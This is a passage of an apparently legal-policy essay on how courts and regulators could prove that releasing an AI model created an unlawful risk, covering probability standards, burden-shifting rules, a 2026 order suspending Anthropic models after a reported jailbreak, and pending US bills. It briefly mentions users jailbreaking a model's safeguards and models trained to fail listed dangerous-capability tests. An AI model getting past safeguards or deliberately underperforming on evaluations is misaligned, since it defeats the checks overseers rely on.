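
The threshold is below the median estimate by:

ln(0.0016 ÷ 0.001) ÷ 1.40 = 0.34 standard deviations

About 63% of a bell curve lies above that point. A fact-finder who accepted everything the expert said would therefore be 63% sure that the release broke the law, which is enough to find the developer liable in a civil case but not to convict it in a criminal one.

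To make the fact-finder more confident, the prosecutor needs either a higher estimate or a narrower range.

| Confidence required | Median needed with a tenfold range | Median needed with a threefold range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| 90% | 0.006 | 0.0024 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 0.026 | 0.0047 |

With the tenfold range, the median estimate must be ten times the legal threshold to give 95% confidence that the risk exceeded it. If a law forbids risks above 0.001, a criminal court could convict only for releases whose risk experts put at about 0.01 or more. Better tests of the safeguards would narrow the range, but they would not reduce uncertainty about the number of attackers.

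The 95% is an illustration, because courts do not fix reasonable doubt at any percentage. One reason, which the chief justice of Victoria, Australia, gives in *Lessons in Mathematics* (Niall, 2025), is that by setting a figure, courts would openly accept that they wrongly convict a certain share of people. Niall also describes an armed-robbery trial in Melbourne in which a telecommunications witness said there was a 95% probability that the defendant's phone had been in a certain area. The appeal judges held that he should not have given a percentage, mainly because the prosecution had not shown that he had the expertise to do so. He had also given different accounts of where the figure came from. An expert who tells jurors there is a 63% chance that the risk was above the threshold should expect similar questions about their expertise and the source of the figure.

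English appeal judges dislike percentages for past events. *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019) quotes and criticizes a passage in which a judge accepted that the chance of a future event can be a percentage, but said that a past event either happened or did not. An endangerment charge involves both kinds of event. The risk on the day of the release was the chance of a future event, so an expert can properly put it at 0.0016. Whether that risk exceeded 0.001 is a question about the past, so an English judge would not want a jury to say it was 63% sure that it did.

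Avoiding percentages altogether can lead to mistakes, as a case Mostyn judged illustrates. A nurse believed that somebody had turned off a sick child's oxygen. Mostyn used illustrative figures of a 45% chance that nobody had, a 33% chance that a student nurse had done it by accident, and a 22% chance that the mother had done it deliberately. If he had treated it as certain that somebody turned off the oxygen, because that was 55% likely, the student nurse would have seemed 60% likely to be responsible, rather than 33%.

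A civil court could make the same mistake with the AI model. Suppose the risk exceeds the threshold only if the safeguards were weak and the model was much better than attackers' other tools. If each condition is 60% likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 36%. A court that decided each question in turn and treated each answer as certain would still find the developer liable.

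### Judging by the average risk

The average of the expert's range is much higher than the median, because the largest values pull it up:

0.0016 × e^(1.40² ÷ 2) = 0.0043

This is more than four times the threshold. About 40% of it comes from the 5% chance that the true risk is above 0.016.

There is a good case for using the average. If 1,000 developers each released a model with this range of estimates, and the ranges were accurate, the models would together add about 4.3 mass-death attacks a year, compared with at most one if every developer had kept within the limit. But a jury that insisted on 95% confidence would acquit all 1,000. A release with a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of adding 0.1 attacks a year has an average risk ten times the limit, but its developer would win even in a civil court.

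*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people making decisions about dangerous technology have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release is in that position and can sensibly use the average. However, a jury deciding whether to convict someone for a past release must acquit if it is unsure.

The main objection to using the average is that a developer could be convicted just because the estimate is uncertain. Suppose another model has a median estimate of 0.0004, well below the threshold, and the same tenfold range. Its average is about 0.0011, so its developer would be guilty despite a 74% chance that the risk was below the threshold. If researchers later narrowed the range to threefold around the same median, the average would fall to 0.0005 and the developer would be innocent, even though the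 model had not changed. Convicting on uncertainty seems fairer if the developer caused the uncertainty by refusing to test, but then the charge should be releasing an untested model.

Whether the average is the right figure depends partly on what the law means by "risk". Suppose a man takes one of ten revolvers from a drawer without looking, points it at a friend and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. Nine of the guns were empty and one had a single round in its six chambers, and nobody can tell afterwards which one he took. If the law requires actual risk, and the court treats whether the gun was loaded as a fact, as Pennsylvania's judges do, there is at most a 10% chance that he endangered anyone, and the jury must acquit. If risk means what a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, he certainly imposed a risk of 1 in 60.

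Under a law based on reasonable estimates, the average can therefore be the risk that the law forbids. The prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a competent person with the developer's evidence would have put the average above the threshold. Legislators should not leave the choice between these readings to a jury, because with the figures here that choice could decide the verdict.

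### When qualified experts disagree

Expert disagreement about the risk should not by itself prevent a conviction, although the developer's lawyers will argue that a lay jury cannot be sure of a risk on which specialists disagree. If that argument always succeeded, any defendant who could find one qualified dissenter could avoid conviction. The disagreement may also be irrelevant. If one expert puts the added risk at 0.002 and another at 0.2, both estimates are above the threshold despite the hundredfold difference. If the estimates are 0.0009 and 0.0011, the experts almost agree, but the jury has good reason to acquit because one estimate is below the threshold.

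Jurors need to know why the defence expert's estimate is lower. Suppose the expert gets 0.0005 by assuming that the safeguards stopped every skilled attacker. If the logs record a skilled attacker getting past them, jurors can reject the estimate and still be sure that the probability was above the threshold. But if the expert assumes that few attackers would have chosen this model, and nobody has measured that, jurors have no good reason to prefer the prosecutor's assumption. If the prosecutor cannot refute a defensible estimate below the threshold, jurors should normally have a reasonable doubt.

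A civil court can resolve the same doubt in favour of safety. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, describes a 1946 dispute in Kentucky in which a railway company wanted to stop a mine from removing the underground coal pillars that supported the mountainside by the railway's tracks. Similar numbers of experts testified on each side, and the trial judge refused to intervene. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. It accepted that the odds were against a deadly landslide, but said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". That approach is reasonable when the remedy is to stop the digging, but in a criminal trial it would mean convicting people who had probably endangered nobody.

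### Choosing what to compare the release with

Experts often estimate a risk from the record of similar cases, but any case is similar to many others in different ways. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the record of AI releases looks like this:

| Comparison group | Releases | Followed by a serious attack on a hospital | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
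| All general-purpose models | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Models good at computer intrusion | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Models whose own testers warned about hospitals | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The prosecutor would choose the 4%. The developer would prefer the whole industry's record, or the three releases most like its own, but three clean releases exclude only rates above about 63%.

The choice of group can make an innocent person look dangerous. Niall writes that after the English doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 patients, a trial monitoring system flagged another doctor with an even higher death rate. This doctor worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and helped his patients to die at home instead of in hospital. He stood out only because the system did not account for the kind of patients he had.

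There is no formula for choosing the right comparison group. An expert should choose it before looking at the rates, based on features that plausibly affect the danger. If the risk is above the threshold in one defensible group and below it in another, jurors have a reason for doubt. Building the estimate step by step, as in the worked estimate, doesn't remove the problem, because each input has its own comparison group. For example, the estimated chance that an attack succeeds depends on which hospitals the expert counts.

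### Convicting on bare statistics

Lawyers have a standard example of why statistics alone should not decide a case. A bus knocks someone down at night in a town where one company, whose buses are all blue, runs 80% of the buses. Nobody saw the colour of the bus. Niall explains that the 80% share alone does not make the blue company liable. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that holding the company liable on that basis would give claimants no reason to look for better evidence and would ignore the possibility that the company was innocent.

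This objection is weaker when the charge is about a probability. The bus was either blue or not, and the 80% is only indirect evidence of its color. But if somebody pushed a blindfolded man in front of the next bus, the same 80% would directly prove the chance that the bus was blue.

An Australian case about the painkiller Vioxx shows the same difference. A man had a heart attack after taking the drug, and the trial judge found that the drug had materially increased his risk. He still lost on appeal, because his other risk factors could explain the heart attack and he could not show that he would have avoided it without the drug. Niall points out that the same population data would plainly have been enough for deciding whether the drug was safe to sell. An endangerment charge is closer to that decision than to the man's claim.

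The bus objection applies again if the prosecutor uses statistics to prove that this particular model was over the threshold. Suppose 90% of models with similar test scores turn out to be over it. This model is still either over it or not, just as the bus was either blue or red, and its developer could fairly ask why nobody tested the model itself.

### The collider lawsuits

In 2008 CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together at very high energies. A few people sued in several countries, fearing that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Eric Johnson reports that the Swiss courts dismissed one case because CERN has legal immunity there. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed another at an early stage in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The Ninth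 Circuit upheld that dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), holding that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle anyone to sue. None of these courts decided whether the collider was dangerous.

In BVerfG (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state must act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, and that science must have practically ruled out an apocalyptic disaster. But the woman who brought the case had to explain how the disaster could happen, and a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. She was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to the translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The judges also said that courts cannot settle scientific disputes and may only check whether the government assessed the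 risk properly.

Eric Johnson thinks judges who cannot check the physics could still estimate how likely the physicists are to be wrong, by looking at how new the theory is, how complicated the argument is, and what pressures the scientists are under. The safety argument for colliders had changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 theorists showed that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then argued that any black hole would evaporate, until a leading physicist questioned that theory in 2004. A 2008 paper relied partly on observations of dead stars. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson adds that independent experts were scarce, because about half the world's particle physicists did research at CERN.

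### When the analysis itself is wrong

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion is right only if its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula:

chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

They suppose that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic, since one analysis of medical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

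Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model of the particular situation, and in the calculations. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied much of the energy. The hospital estimate could fail in a similar way if it assumed that attackers worked alone when they shared methods.

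Suppose the developer's expert puts the added risk at one in a million, and the analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the risk averages 0.0043 when the analysis is flawed, the overall risk is about 44 in a million. The expert was far too confident, but the risk is still less than a twentieth of the threshold, so the prosecutor cannot prove danger merely by pointing out that the defence might be wrong.

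The possibility of a flaw is a bigger problem for her own case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her expert's whole approach is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the risk is as likely to be below the threshold as above it. Even if the expert's calculation left no doubt that the risk was above the threshold, the fact-finder could be only 95% sure. If the calculation gave a 95% chance, the fact-finder's confidence would fall to about 90%.

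Jurors should want a specific reason to doubt the prosecution's experts. Experts in every field have been wrong before, and if that were enough to acquit, no prosecution that relied on experts could succeed. The German judges' demand for a coherent account is a useful guide, although a criminal defendant does not have to prove the prosecutor's model wrong. Showing that the model ignores shared attack methods could be enough to raise reasonable doubt.

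Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate with a separate argument. The prosecutor could commission one analysis that estimates the risk from tests of the model and another that estimates it from records of past attacks. If each has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But if both teams took the number of attackers from the same police report, a mistake in that report would affect both analyses.

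## Rules that shift or lighten the burden of proof

Legislators who expect doubts like these to defeat too many prosecutions can change what the prosecutor has to prove, or make the developer prove part of the case. Courts applying such rules will convict more of the developers who created a forbidden risk, but also some who did not.

### Making the employer prove its precautions

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that an employer's work exposed someone to a risk, meaning any possibility of danger that is not trivial or fanciful. Section 40 then requires the employer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. A precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

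A juror who thinks there is a 45% chance that the employer did everything practicable seriously doubts its guilt but must still convict. The Court of Appeal accepted this result in *R v Davies* (2002). It reasoned that the Act regulates people who have chosen to run a business, that employers know best what precautions they considered, and that a conviction on these charges could not lead to prison. The last reason no longer holds, because individuals have faced up to two years in prison since 2009.

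If an AI statute copied this design, the prosecutor in the hospital case would have to prove only that the release exposed patients to a more than fanciful risk, and a rerun of the intrusion tests might be enough. The developer would have to justify its precautions. It might have to explain, for example, why it could not delay the release for a month to test the safeguards that the managers added. That seems fair, because the developer knows what the delay would have cost. It would be much less fair to make the developer prove how many criminals want to attack hospitals, since the police probably know more about that.

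A harsher statute could make the developer prove that the whole risk was below the threshold. On the expert's evidence in the hospital case, there was a 63% chance that the added risk exceeded the threshold. If 100 developers faced the same evidence, and the expert's range was accurate, about 63 would have broken the law and 37 would not. The ordinary criminal standard would acquit all 100, while the reverse burden would convict them all.

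A milder rule would require the developer only to produce some evidence that its safeguards were adequate. The prosecutor would then have to disprove that defence beyond reasonable doubt. This rule would protect innocent developers well, but it would not help the prosecutor much in the hospital case, because any competent defence lawyer could find some evidence that the safeguards were adequate.

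### California's warning law

Under Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, a business must warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Someone who sues has to prove the exposure and the missing warning, but not the size of the risk. The business can escape liability by proving that the exposure poses no significant risk. For cancer, that usually means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

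This burden can be hard to meet. Roasting coffee beans produces acrylamide, a listed chemical, and a private group sued Starbucks and other companies for selling coffee without a warning. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled against the companies because they had not proved that the risk was acceptable. The group did not have to prove that coffee had given anyone cancer. The following year, state regulators adopted a rule that the chemicals in roasted coffee pose no significant risk of cancer.

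An AI law similar to Proposition 65 could list dangerous abilities, such as helping intruders disable hospital systems, and require developers to warn the likely targets. The hospitals would then have learned what the testers found. Proposition 65 carries civil penalties but no prison time, so a mistaken judgment harms the defendant less than a mistaken conviction would.

But its cancer standard looks at each person's risk, which works poorly for rare catastrophes. In the worked estimate, the release added 0.0016 mass-death attacks a year, which would cause an average of 0.8 deaths a year if each attack killed 500 people. Among 40 million people, that is a risk of about 1.4 in a million per person over a 70-year lifetime, well below the limit of 10 in a million. If each attack killed 5,000 people, the risk would be about 14 in a million, over the limit. Nobody can say which assumption is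 right, so the side with the burden of proof would probably lose.

### Limits written into the statute

Under a drink-driving law with a fixed alcohol limit, the prosecutor still has to prove the reading beyond reasonable doubt, so the presumption of innocence formally remains. But a driver who was over the limit cannot avoid conviction by proving that he drove well on an empty road.

An AI statute could similarly ban the release of any model that, with its safeguards on, completes more than 10% of a list of intrusion tasks. Developers could check this before a release, and no jury would have to estimate the number of attackers. The prosecutor would still need enough test runs. Two successes in 10 runs would not prove a rate above 10%, because a model with a rate of exactly 10% would succeed at least twice about 26% of the time. Sixteen successes in 100 would be much better evidence, because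 the same model would succeed at least 16 times only about 4% of the time.

The limit itself is harder to justify. Alcohol limits rest on decades of crash records, but nobody has comparable records for AI models, and a limit that seemed right when it was set could be wrong within a year. Developers might also train their models to fail the listed tasks while leaving similar abilities untouched.

Legislators could soften the rule by letting a developer over the limit prove that its model was not dangerous, for instance by showing that attackers already had an equally good tool. This would also reverse the burden of proof, but only for developers whose models had produced a worrying result.

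### When nobody ran the test

A statute could also presume that an untested model is dangerous. Such a presumption is reasonable only if skipping the tests makes danger likely. Canada's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone who possessed an illegal drug meant to sell it unless he proved otherwise. The court struck down the presumption, partly because possessing a small quantity does not rationally suggest an intention to sell.

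Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that developers skip the tests for half of the dangerous models and a fifth of the safe ones. That leaves 50 dangerous models and 180 safe ones untested. An untested model is therefore more than twice as likely as the average model to be dangerous, but a presumption that untested models are dangerous would still be wrong 78% of the time.

In American criminal trials, judges may tell jurors that they can infer one fact from another if the inference is reasonable, but not that they must presume an element of the crime unless the defendant disproves it. A jury could therefore treat a cancelled test as evidence against the developer, but could not convict on the cancellation alone if danger was an element of the crime.

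In the hospital case, the developer tested the model but may never have tested the safeguards it added afterwards. A narrower rule could treat untested safeguards as useless unless the developer showed that they worked. In the worked estimate, all 20 attackers would then get the model's help, and the added risk would rise tenfold to 0.016. With the same uncertainty around the higher estimate, the fact-finder's confidence that the risk exceeded the limit would rise from 63% to about 98%, which could turn an acquittal into a conviction.

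If the developer kept a copy of what it released, experts can test the safeguards and no presumption is needed. The presumption makes most sense against a company that destroyed the copy or refuses to let anyone examine it. Civil courts already let juries infer that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case.

### Leaving the danger to the sentence

Prosecutors could charge a simpler offence, such as releasing a model without the required tests, and wait until sentencing to argue that the release was dangerous. In Joseph Thorn's asbestos case, prosecutors had to prove danger at sentencing only on the balance of probabilities. But years of the accused's prison sentence may then depend on a fact that no jury found.

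The US Constitution limits this tactic. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) applied the rule to criminal fines. A jury had convicted a gas company of storing mercury without a permit, an offence with a maximum fine of $50,000 a day. The trial judge counted 762 days and put the maximum at $38.1 million, but the US Supreme Court held that the jury had to decide how many days the offence had lasted.

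If an AI law raised the maximum fine from $1 million to $100 million for a dangerous model, an American prosecutor would have to prove the danger to the jury. Without that proof, a judge could still consider the danger when choosing a sentence within the ordinary maximum. That is fair if the maximum suits the offence of skipping a test, but much less fair if the law allows 20 years in prison for a skipped test just to give judges room to punish danger.

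### The order that took two models offline

Officials can also stop a deployment without prosecuting anyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals after learning that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 days earlier, suspended access for everyone and restored the models on 1 July.

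The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* objects that the order carried criminal penalties but was issued without a formal process or notice to customers. Published accounts disagree on whom the order covered. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) describes a ban on use by US citizens in the United States, which would be a strange use of an export law.

Little of the evidence became public beyond the claim that a jailbreak existed. Anthropic argued that the problem was less serious than officials claimed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the concern vague and blamed a misunderstanding. LawAI thinks the wisdom of the order depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) points out that the government has no clear answer on what evidence should trigger such an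 order or how the public will know it was justified. Amodei himself had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model when outside assessments show unacceptable risks.

A prosecutor who charged Anthropic with endangerment would have had to prove far more, including that the jailbreak worked on the public version, how often it worked, what harmful help it produced, and what attackers could have done without it. She would also have had to show that this help created a risk above the legal threshold. Anthropic's experts could have tested the same jailbreak. If the crime required awareness of the danger, she would have needed evidence of what Anthropic knew before the release.

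The government may have had stronger evidence and kept it secret. It also needed less proof to take a product offline for 19 days than to send somebody to prison, because it could restore the product if it was wrong.

### Who has to convince whom

Congress is considering several ways to make such decisions, but none had become law by early December 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its severity limits are the same as those in California's and New York's laws. But it also covers help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", so it could apply to the hospital case, which those laws probably don't cover. The bill counts only help that isn't publicly available, and the developer would presumably argue that a rival's public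 model already offered the same help.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, without notice if the danger was too urgent to allow it. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing and would get a decision within another 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time.

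The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. With a few exceptions for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued. A suspension as short as the one in June could therefore end before a judge looked at the evidence.

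Anthropic's proposal would give the judge a much larger role. Under a leaked draft that Politico published on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

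Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make court orders harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized a separate provision that lets evaluators certify themselves, predicting that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim reports that Cimino also suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

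Calvin's first objection is sound, but the FRONTIER Act has the opposite gap. Its emergency powers do not require the Secretary to weigh what people would lose if the model went offline, such as software repairs at hospitals.

How a judge reads "imminent" could also decide a case. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster could be years away. If a judge read Anthropic's draft as requiring an attack to be close, the government would lose the hospital case, where the release adds an average of one mass-death attack every 625 years.

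Senators have discussed a plan closer to the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the government could block certain models and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would go further by requiring approval before an advanced model's release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under a licensing scheme, the applicant normally has to satisfy the regulator, so uncertainty about the danger could keep a model off the market.

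The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the bill's sponsors, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

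| Proposal | Main evidence | Who decides | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed outside assessors' reports, the Secretary's own assessment | Commerce Secretary, with limited court review | Temporary suspension, civil penalties, prison for wilfully breaking an order |
| Anthropic's draft | The department's own case, made separately from the evaluators' findings | Federal court | Court order blocking the model |
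| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations' assessments | Regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests by government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Blocked release, civil penalties, liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three bills in Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July text, it would not override stronger state laws.

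Court review without deference to the agency protects a developer from a mistaken or politically motivated order. But it takes time, and it requires a judge to settle technical disputes that a specialist agency is better equipped to handle. A sensible rule would let officials suspend a deployment for a few weeks, on evidence they must disclose to the company, and require a court's independent judgment before a longer suspension.

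### Disobeying an order

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also make it a crime to wilfully break an emergency order, punishable by up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The prosecutor would have to prove the order and the wilful violation but, unlike in an endangerment case, not the danger. The bill also bars courts from re-examining a final order's validity in enforcement proceedings. If that bar covers criminal trials, a jury could convict a manager without hearing any evidence about the risk.

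The U.S. Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), when it upheld convictions for selling beef above wartime price limits. The defendants could not challenge the limits at their criminal trial, but Congress had given them a separate procedure for that. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could also challenge a final order separately, but the reviewing court would decide only whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably. A manager could therefore go to prison for keeping a harmless model online because an official had made a reasonable mistake about it.

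That is a serious drawback, although the manager would have had a clear instruction to stop. The rule would not punish the original release in the hospital case, because no order existed that day. If the Secretary had read the testers' report a month later and ordered the model offline, the prosecutor would only need to prove that the managers knew of the order and show from server logs that they deliberately kept the model running.
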